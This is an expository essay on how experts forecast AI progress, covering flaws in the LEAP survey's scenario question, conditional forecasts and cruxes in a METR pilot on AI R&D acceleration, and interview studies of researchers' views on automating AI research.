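Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, explained the difference with an election. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

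Suppose a panelist thinks the rapid scenario has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, she expects 90% of the panel to vote for it. If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to vote for it, because people read the scenarios differently. Her expected share of votes for "rapid" is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

LEAP scores answers like this by squared error, so her best answer is the expected value, 30%, even though she believes 20%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two results.

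To work out her own probability from her answer, you need to know how accurate she expects the panel to be. An answer of 23% implies a probability of about 11% if she expects 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, but about 21% if she expects 5% to do so.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal found that the question had been stated in three different ways. The report's main text presented the answers as the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote described them as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the survey itself had asked what percentage of panelists would choose it. If the report's writers could confuse these, respondents probably did too, especially since the scenarios filled about three pages and the question was not repeated after them. One superforecaster on the panel said he had taken the question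 to mean the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The published averages may therefore combine answers to two or three different questions.

### The objections and the institute's reply

Bouchard published the criticism in November 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and began with a different complaint. Even the slow scenario describes considerable progress, and panelists had no lower option. For example, it includes working household robots by the end of 2030, while the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot. Someone who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level would have to predict votes for "slow", as would someone who expected a good deal more progress. Making the lowest option this ambitious might also lead all panelists to expect more progress.

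One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that experts gave "slow" only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't find it too ambitious. Bouchard answered, correctly, that nobody can detect the effect of a question's wording from a single version. AI Impacts found its 69-year gap only because it had asked about human-level AI in two ways, while LEAP asked about the scenarios in only one way.

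The institute first agreed to add the words "best matching" when reporting the results, but defended calling the figures probabilities. After titotal took up the argument, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

The institute still defended the question itself. People in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, so a plain question about progress would have no agreed answer to score forecasts against, whereas a vote would have a result. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn man called Bob who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his peers will say is more useful than his own opinion, and the institute can reward him for being right. Karger also objected that this error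 had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence.

These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't explain why the institute left out the direct question. As titotal pointed out, someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel may give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested first asking each person for a plain probability, which would record their belief, and then for a prediction about the panel, which the institute could score.

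### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

Forecasts can be spread out for two reasons. Each person may be unsure, or each may be fairly sure of something different. LEAP's quantiles make it possible to separate the two. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three figures and then pool all the curves into one distribution. Leaving aside the survey weights, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits into two parts:

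total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ)²

Here μᵢ is the mean of person i's curve, σᵢ is its standard deviation, and μ is the average of all the means. The first term is the forecasters' own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. Statisticians call this formula the law of total variance.

For example, two people might forecast a percentage with means of 20 and 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. The average of σᵢ² is 100. Each mean is 10 away from the overall mean of 30, so the second term is also 100, and each term is half of the total. If both people become more confident and their standard deviations fall to 5, the first term drops to 25 while the second stays at 100. Disagreement then accounts for 80% of the total, although the two means are as far apart as before.

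Across all the LEAP questions that used quantiles, 49% of the variation in expert forecasts came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A chart that shows only each expert's median therefore leaves out about half of the spread. Among the public, forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 37% of the variation. Members of the public may disagree with each other more than experts do, or each may be more certain.

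The split depends partly on the fitted curves. Half of each person's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where the curve is extrapolated, and extreme values strongly affect a variance. The split also does not describe the question on speed, for which panelists gave single figures.

Experts do not seem to disagree along professional lines. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every forecast with a clear direction of progress. They found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. With only 68 to 119 people in each group, they could have missed modest differences. Still, the results give little support to the common idea that economists are sceptical and company staff are enthusiastic.

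### Is the argument about pace or about effects?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used the same three scenarios but asked for probabilities directly. It surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. That is about ten points above the 28% share of votes that LEAP's experts had predicted for "slow". The difference might be due to the wording or to the different respondents.

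Economists who disagree about growth may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues asked for each economic forecast four times, once overall and once for each of the three scenarios, assuming it had come true. The overall forecast should equal the average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each scenario.

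A simplified case with two scenarios shows how this can locate the source of a disagreement. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. Suppose instead that both give it a 30% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 8%. Their forecasts are then 2.3% and 3.8%, which are much further apart even though the two agree about the pace of AI.

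Karger and colleagues found that real disagreement looks more like the second case. Most of the variance in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. This went against Cunningham's 2025 argument that the main dispute is about how fast AI's capabilities will improve. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together but spread out under the rapid scenario. Their central forecast under that scenario was growth of 3.5% a year, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. Both changes are large but have precedents in American history, and 3.5% growth is far below the roughly 19% a year needed to double output in four years, as in Christiano's test.

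This result doesn't show that economists agree about takeoff. The scenarios stop at 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still disagree about whether AI then levels off or goes on to superintelligence, and the method would treat that as disagreement about economic effects. But the result does mean that a growth forecast is a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI's capabilities.

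### Wave 4 and the feedback loop

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI R&D. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the team designed it to collect forecasts about the mechanism behind a possible explosion in AI capabilities. The forecasts in that summary address this mechanism indirectly, through coding ability, hiring, company values and data centres.

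Panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Each additional solved problem raises the score by almost seven points, so the benchmark is a rough measure of whether AI can speed up research.

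The median expert also expected the value per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and the capacity of very large data centres to reach 92 gigawatts, 2.6 times the 2024 level. Panelists who gave similar numbers disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some attributed high valuations and the building boom to a bubble, an explanation that doesn't require the feedback loop, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

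### Wave 8 and the people who answered twice

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question that had been asked only in the first. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% among the levels to show how likely they thought AI was to be at each by 2040.

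The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who rated "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. New panel members cannot explain these changes, since the same people answered both times.

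The comparison also shows individual changes that two surveys of different people would have missed. After nine months of the same news, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Those who stayed on the panel may differ from those who left. The question also measures impact by 2040, which could be large after either a slow or a fast takeoff.

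Wave 8 also included a question about the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

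Someone who gave exactly the median answers would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and reach 50% only some years later, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100.

The same wave included questions on when the rapid scenario would arrive and what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute left those results out of its summary. Asking for a date avoids one weakness of the original scenario question by letting people say that rapid progress will come after 2030.

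The forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative about speed. When the survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed) and gave an even chance of 8 hours by 2030. In these forecasts, the time horizon more than doubles in about eight months, then takes as long as four years to more than double again. At the earlier pace, it would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027.

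Together, these medians imply a marked slowdown after 2026. The superforecasters' medians, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028, imply a milder one. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow. Others may not have noticed what their answers to the two questions implied together. Medians from separate questions also need not describe any one person's view.

Later waves have focused more on what AI might do than on how fast it will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which covered possible benefits, including longer lives. The vote on the original three scenarios is due in December 2030.

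## Conditional forecasts that look for the source of a disagreement

A conditional forecast gives a probability or an estimate assuming that some other event has happened. The economists who forecast growth separately under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were making conditional forecasts. Researchers can also use them to find out what evidence would bring two camps closer together. They ask both camps for the probability of a sharp acceleration in AI progress, ask again assuming that AI has passed some test, and check whether the second pair of answers is closer than the first.

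If they are, the test is a crux, a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people towards each other. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) gives language models a recipe for finding cruxes: break the main question into four to eight sub-questions, keep those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, and focus on the ones that would most shift the overall probability. But people can also agree about a sub-question and disagree about what follows from it. Write A for the acceleration and E for AI passing the test. For a consistent forecaster, the weighted average from the growth study becomes

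P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E).

Suppose Ana gives AI an 80% chance of passing a test and Ben gives it 20%. Both put the chance of acceleration at 30% if AI passes and 5% if it fails. Their overall forecasts are 25% and 10%, and they will agree once they see the result. Now suppose both give AI a 50% chance of passing, and both still put the chance of acceleration at 5% if it fails, but Ana says 45% if it passes and Ben says 15%. Their overall forecasts are again 25% and 10%, but a pass would widen the gap between them from 15 points to 30. A survey without conditional questions would record the same two numbers in both cases.

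The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this approach in a months-long collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes it as a way to compare people's models of the world. Everyone answers many conditional questions about the same final outcome, and the researchers see which suppositions matter to each person's forecast.

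### A pilot study of threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI R&D automation in a small pilot study, which METR published in August 2025 as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They wanted to know what people should expect if an AI scores well on a test of AI research ability, and where experts disagree most about that.

Eight "experts" and ten superforecasters took part. The experts qualified through technical AI research or experience forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine learning research. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends. METR acknowledges that the eight do not represent AI experts in general, and the study is closer to a comparison of two kinds of forecaster than to a comparison of AI researchers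 and outsiders.

The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress that had taken a year would then take four months.

Effective compute expresses all the progress between two models as if it had come from computing power alone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an early use in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AGI, which converted better algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computing power. In the pilot, the growth in effective compute between an earlier and a later model is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms of the earlier model's day, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the later model used five times the computing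 power and its algorithms needed only a tenth as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fiftyfold.

Because these factors multiply, a threefold acceleration cubes the annual growth factor instead of tripling it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts recent growth in the effective compute used for AI training at about tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years, and fitting that growth into two years takes a thousandfold increase a year, not thirtyfold. If growth between 2018 and 2024 was only fourfold a year, the target falls to about 4,000-fold in two years, or 64-fold a year. METR also describes a threefold acceleration as repeating, every year, the progress made in the roughly three years from just before ChatGPT to the release of GPT-5. That is the same target only if AI progressed as fast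 in those years as it did on average between 2018 and 2024.

The deadline makes the question harder to interpret. Two full years have to fit in before 2029, so the last possible period starts around the beginning of 2027. A forecaster who is certain that AI progress will continue at its old pace through 2027 and then triple would expect four years' worth of progress in 2027 and 2028. The question requires six, so her answer would be close to zero. Like LEAP's scenarios for 2030, the question therefore combines a timeline with a takeoff speed.

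Someone must also decide when two models perform equally well. No single benchmark suits models of very different ability. Earlier research usually measured how well a model predicts text, which misses improvements from later training, such as learning to reason. METR and the institute therefore imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. The panel is hypothetical, unlike the people due to vote on LEAP's scenarios in 2030, and unless someone convenes it, nobody can say for certain which forecasts were right. Even a real panel would have to guess how well old algorithms would have worked at a scale nobody tried.

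### Which test results would change people's minds

The table shows the two groups' forecasts of a threefold acceleration, first without any supposition and then with each of three:

| Supposition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Median 20% | Median 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | Median 20.5% | Median 18% |
| AI scores above human level on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
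| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

Supposing that AI outperforms people on month-long projects had the clearest effect. It narrowed the gap between the medians from 12 points to 2.5, a 79% reduction, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

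If one person held both of the superforecasters' medians, the formula for consistent forecasts would limit that person's probability of AI succeeding at the projects to 44%, since 18% multiplied by that probability could not exceed 8%. This suggests that the superforecasters started low partly because they doubted that AI would soon be able to do such research. The experts' half-point move is harder to interpret, because they may have expected AI to succeed anyway or thought that success would be weak evidence about acceleration.

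METR's conclusion is also more reliable if AI succeeds than if it fails. Suppose the experts give success a 50% chance and the superforecasters give it 25%. After a failure, consistent forecasts would be 19.5% and about 4.7%, nearly 15 points apart and further than at the start. The gap would shrink after a failure only if the experts had been very confident of success and lowered their forecasts sharply.

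These calculations treat each group as one person, which medians do not justify. The median of ten answers is the average of the fifth and sixth when ranked. If four superforecasters stayed below 8% and four stayed above 18%, the two in the middle could have produced the whole shift. Two groups' medians can also match while their members' forecasts remain far apart. Showing that individuals converged requires each person's forecasts before and after the supposition, which METR says are in the institute's fuller write-up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, repeats the medians of 20%, 8% and 18%.

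RE-Bench, METR's own set of research engineering tasks, was a poor crux because participants either already expected a high score or thought it would mean little. They considered a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores. One participant already expected "superhuman coding" and so thought AI very likely to reach it. Someone who gives such a score a 95% chance and acceleration a 20% chance cannot consistently raise the chance of acceleration above about 21% on learning of the score, however important they think it is. Another participant gave the score at least a 50% chance, which leaves much more room to update, but expected developers to train towards the test, perhaps unintentionally, without the skills carrying over to other work. A third thought the benchmark captured too little of the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs.

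The groups disagreed about more than AI's abilities. When asked to suppose that AI could replace human researchers, some superforecasters still doubted that progress would triple. The experts put the chance of tripling at about 20% if AI beats people at month-long projects, and at over 50% if it can replace human researchers. They evidently thought that a researcher's job involves much more than such projects, which is close to Narayanan's distinction between automating tasks and automating a process.

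Forethought's model gives a similar figure to the experts'. It gives about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI R&D, at least three years of progress will happen in one year or less. But the model's main inputs, such as the size of the initial speed-up, are uncertain judgements. A 2026 review by the think tank IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but found that how much acceleration would follow is less well understood.

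Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster than before, and that the most likely source of acceleration was post-training, the techniques developers apply to a model after its initial training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* offers some evidence for Erdil's argument that limited computing power would hold back automated research. Its review of past research, with some small-scale tests, found that researchers had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances, so they could not simply scale them up from smaller versions.

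### What acceleration would do to society

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences of acceleration. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events as rough signs of explosive growth or instability, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

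Supposing a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not narrow this gap. Both groups raised their forecasts substantially and by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that their forecasts hardly changed in percentage points. The gap therefore widened in percentage points, while the ratio between the two groups' forecasts stayed about the same. For example, if both groups had doubled their forecasts from 18% and 0.5%, the gap would have grown from 17.5 points to 35, but the experts' forecast would still have been 36 times as high. For month-long projects, the gap narrowed on both measures.

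The written rationales showed that participants had interpreted the same condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes or a COVID-level disaster, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

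Suppose a superforecaster thinks the acceleration has an even chance of meaning AGI, and that only AGI could cause the extreme event. Telling her that AGI has arrived would double her forecast, so the different readings would still leave an 18-fold difference out of the original 36-fold one. They could explain the whole gap only if she thought the acceleration had less than a 3% chance of meaning AGI. At any higher chance, the rest of the gap must come from beliefs about what AGI would do. A question that supposed both the acceleration and AGI would have tested this directly. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another approach, in which forecasters borrow the other person's breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities.

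Eighteen participants are too few to establish where experts in general disagree, and METR calls the results only suggestive. It also warns that some group figures are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. If the two middle answers in a group are 0.1% and 10%, for example, the median is about 5%, which nobody answered. But the larger study by Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement about AI's effects than about its pace. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that this study drew on 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

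### Checking whether people update as they predicted

METR recommended studying the disagreement about social effects more deeply before running a larger, more representative survey. By November 2026, METR had listed no such survey among its research or notes, though its staff had looked for direct evidence that discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cyber security were speeding up. The institute's closest successor to the pilot is the fourth wave of LEAP.

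AI has since come closer to meeting the pilot's most informative condition. In April 2026, METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line codebase. But rebuilding existing software is not an open-ended research project, so this result alone does not show that AI has met the condition.

A conditional forecast also records only how people expect to change their minds, and they may react differently when the evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a study that could compare the expected changes with the actual ones. Active Site was running a randomized trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. It wanted superforecasters and experts to predict the results and to record in advance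 how each possible result would change their forecasts of biological risk. Once respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their forecasts of that risk fell into a notably narrower range. Because they had seen both, it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the trial's results and how much from their peers' forecasts.

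## Interviews with the people who build AI

Participants in METR's pilot understood the same condition differently, and this became clear only from their written reasons. An interviewer can discover such differences immediately by asking what the person means. In a semi-structured interview, everyone gets the same main questions, but the interviewer can follow up on answers, and the person can raise topics nobody thought to ask about. This takes time, so the samples are small. Three studies have interviewed AI researchers about AI R&D automation, reaching at most 38 people in total, compared with 2,778 in the 2023 survey.

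### From a conversation to a count

The researchers first write a protocol, which lists the questions and optional follow-ups. They record and transcribe the interviews and usually remove the names, so that company staff can speak without representing their employer. They then do qualitative coding, which means labelling passages of text. For example, they might give every passage about a shortage of chips the label "compute". They group related labels into themes, such as "constraints", and count how many transcripts contain each theme.

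These counts show how many interviewees mentioned a point, but they are easy to misread as votes. If 11 of 25 people name compute as a constraint, the other 14 haven't denied it, since they may think it unimportant or may have spent the hour on something else. A survey would have let all 25 answer the question directly.

### When AI takes over the coding

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Owen asked them to describe their daily work before asking what AI would automate.

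All eight interviewees said that coding and debugging took up a lot of their time. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing what to investigate, which seemed to take much less time. They all expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on AI research.

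Owen showed participants two test tasks, one of which was to fix a bug in machine learning code, and asked what would follow if AI could do such work. Six expected a substantial effect on their own work, but the two pessimists did not. A survey might have recorded this split without explaining it. Owen points out that the pessimists may have expected the same progress in AI as everyone else but doubted that it would help much. One participant argued that when an experiment is new, writing the code yourself is part of understanding it.

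Summaries of interviews can lose distinctions that participants made. Owen reports that one participant gave a 20–50% productivity improvement as an "extremely optimistic" upper bound. In the quoted remark, the participant calls the figure "pretty optimistic" and applies it to AI working as a co-pilot. The same person said the real question was when AI would replace researchers' labour instead of complementing it, and thought autonomous agents might bring a sudden acceleration. Repeating the percentage without this context makes an upper bound for co-pilots look like one for AI in general.

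Another participant said that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. If AI does a share s of someone's work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the work goes

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. A share of 60% gives a 2.5-fold speed-up, and the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot would need two-thirds. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments take time to run and people have to check the results. As one participant pointed out, when an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

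AI has since moved towards what the two optimists described. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, September 2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

### When labour is no longer scarce

Owen's participants discussed partial automation, while Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about what would happen after full automation. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each with that employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its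 computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday does not necessarily accomplish as much as a human workday.

The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how long it would take to make progress that would normally take several years:

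| Researcher | Past project | 3 years' progress | 10 years' progress | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 2 years | 4–5 years | 30 years' progress in 10 years |
| 2 | 2–10 times | Not given | Not given | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | Not given | Not given | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 0.3 years | 3–4 years | Not given |
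| 5 | Not given | 1 year | 1–2 years | Not given |

Forethought summarizes the overall pace as perhaps 2 to 20 times faster. The figure of 20 comes from one person, and Researcher 1's answer for three years' progress, 1.5 times, falls below the range. Even the highest estimate is far smaller than a 900-fold increase in labour.

The researchers also disagreed about whether progress would keep accelerating, which the range does not show. Researcher 4 described a burst that fades. The first three years' worth of progress would come at ten times the usual pace, but the next seven years' worth would take about three more years, a little over twice the usual pace. Researcher 5 described something closer to an intelligence explosion, with the first three years' worth taking one year. If ten years' worth takes two years, the remaining seven come in the second year, so the pace rises from three times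 the usual rate to seven.

Most of the five interviewees said the main bottleneck was the time and computing power needed for experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. But the scenario encourages this answer because it multiplies labour by 900 while leaving the growth of computing power unchanged, and the script includes repeated questions about bottlenecks.

The researchers' views on ways around the bottleneck are more informative. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments need little computing power, and the main delay is writing the code, which AI would remove. But one researcher warned that some techniques work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4. Erdil and Davidson's argument about computing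 power therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, which researchers can measure.

Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade.

### A shared path and a disputed end

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI, which in turn makes still better AI). Eight came from workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through contacts from the ML Alignment &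 Theory Scholars programme, which funded the study. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early part of this path in the company's own history, from chatbots that produced snippets of code to agents that wrote and edited entire files. Coding agents already existed when the interviews took place, so the participants were partly describing the present, and their agreement is weaker evidence about the future than it first appears.

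Participants disagreed about what happens once AI can develop AI autonomously. In sixteen transcripts, they expressed doubt about explosive growth, though only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. A later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), explains that the dispute is about the word "recursive". Participants accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether and how soon the improvements would compound into a runaway process, a question that Good's argument also leaves open.

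Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

One participant, a company researcher, expected METR's time horizon to keep doubling about every four months and thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, which would put them 20 months out, in spring 2027. Another, a PhD student, answered the same kind of question by saying that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. The student argued that models tend to learn what is typical, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the exceptional ideas. The researcher's trend can be extended to research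 if research is just a longer task, but if it requires a different ability, the trend may continue without AI learning to do research. Field reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers.

### Why companies and universities differ

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company researchers reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work, but academics had often given it little thought.

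Company researchers said they had seen progress up close. One former employee said people inside the labs remembered the old arguments for why progress would stop and had watched them turn out to be false. Participants at the companies acknowledged that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier labs. More sceptical participants said the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

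Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. One professor said that people who don't criticize seem not to know enough, and another academic said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Decades of unfulfilled promises about AI also give academics a reason for doubt.

First-hand experience is the only one of these explanations that gives a reason to trust the company researchers' forecasts more. Selection, commercial incentives and fear of ridicule could produce the same split even if neither group knew more. The four former company researchers offer a rough test, because they have seen progress from inside but no longer work for the companies. Their views of the path were mixed, which suggests that experience alone doesn't lead researchers to the same view. But four people are a small sample, and some may have left because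 they already disagreed with their colleagues.

The interviewees' views did not divide neatly between academia and industry. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would one day suddenly start working. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that many staff at frontier companies expect AI to automate their jobs soon, but that their expectations "vary wildly as to when".

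LEAP found few differences between professions in its much larger panel. Both results can be right, because LEAP compared numerical forecasts, many of them about things other than AI research, while Field and colleagues asked about the path to automating AI research and how people talk about it at work. LEAP also recruited few company staff. Field and colleagues' sample of seven company researchers and nine academics, five of them PhD students, is too small to show that the two professions forecast differently. The interviewees could not respond to each other's explanations, as people can at a workshop like the one Toner and colleagues held.

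### How far to trust the counts

Like LEAP's organisers, Field and colleagues asked early participants to suggest others, including people who might disagree with them. The mix of opinions depends partly on whom the participants know and how hard the interviewers look for dissent. The searches and workshops had already favoured people who work on self-improving AI or write about it. The study can therefore show that a view exists and why someone holds it, but not how common it is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about consensus.

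Field developed the labels alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have found doubt about explosive growth in the same 16 transcripts. Researchers usually check this by having two people label the transcripts separately and calculating Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each find doubt in 16 of 25 transcripts and agree on 19 of the 25 (76%). If each had picked 16 at random, they would still agree on about 54% on average. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.76 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.48, which is much less reassuring than 76%.

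"Doubt" is also a broad label. The paper counts 16 transcripts that name possible constraints on the path to autonomous research, and 16 that express scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints. If these are the same transcripts, someone may count as a sceptic just for mentioning that computing power could run short. Some of the paper's other counts are inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research models for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did. The paper also states in one place that all but one participant accepted the possibility of autonomous improvement, and in another that two dismissed it.

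For the charts that compare groups, Field and colleagues had Claude classify each transcript in a separate session. In their published example prompt, they sensibly ask for supporting quotations and allow the answer "no clear position", but they also tell Claude whether the participant works at a frontier lab, a university or elsewhere. They adapted similar prompts for the other charts, including the one on how clear the path to automation looks. If Claude associates academics with scepticism, it may classify an academic with ambiguous views as a sceptic and a company researcher with equally ambiguous views as a believer, which would exaggerate the split. Removing the affiliation and running the classification again would be an easy way to test this. They report neither such a test nor a comparison of Claude's labels with a person's.

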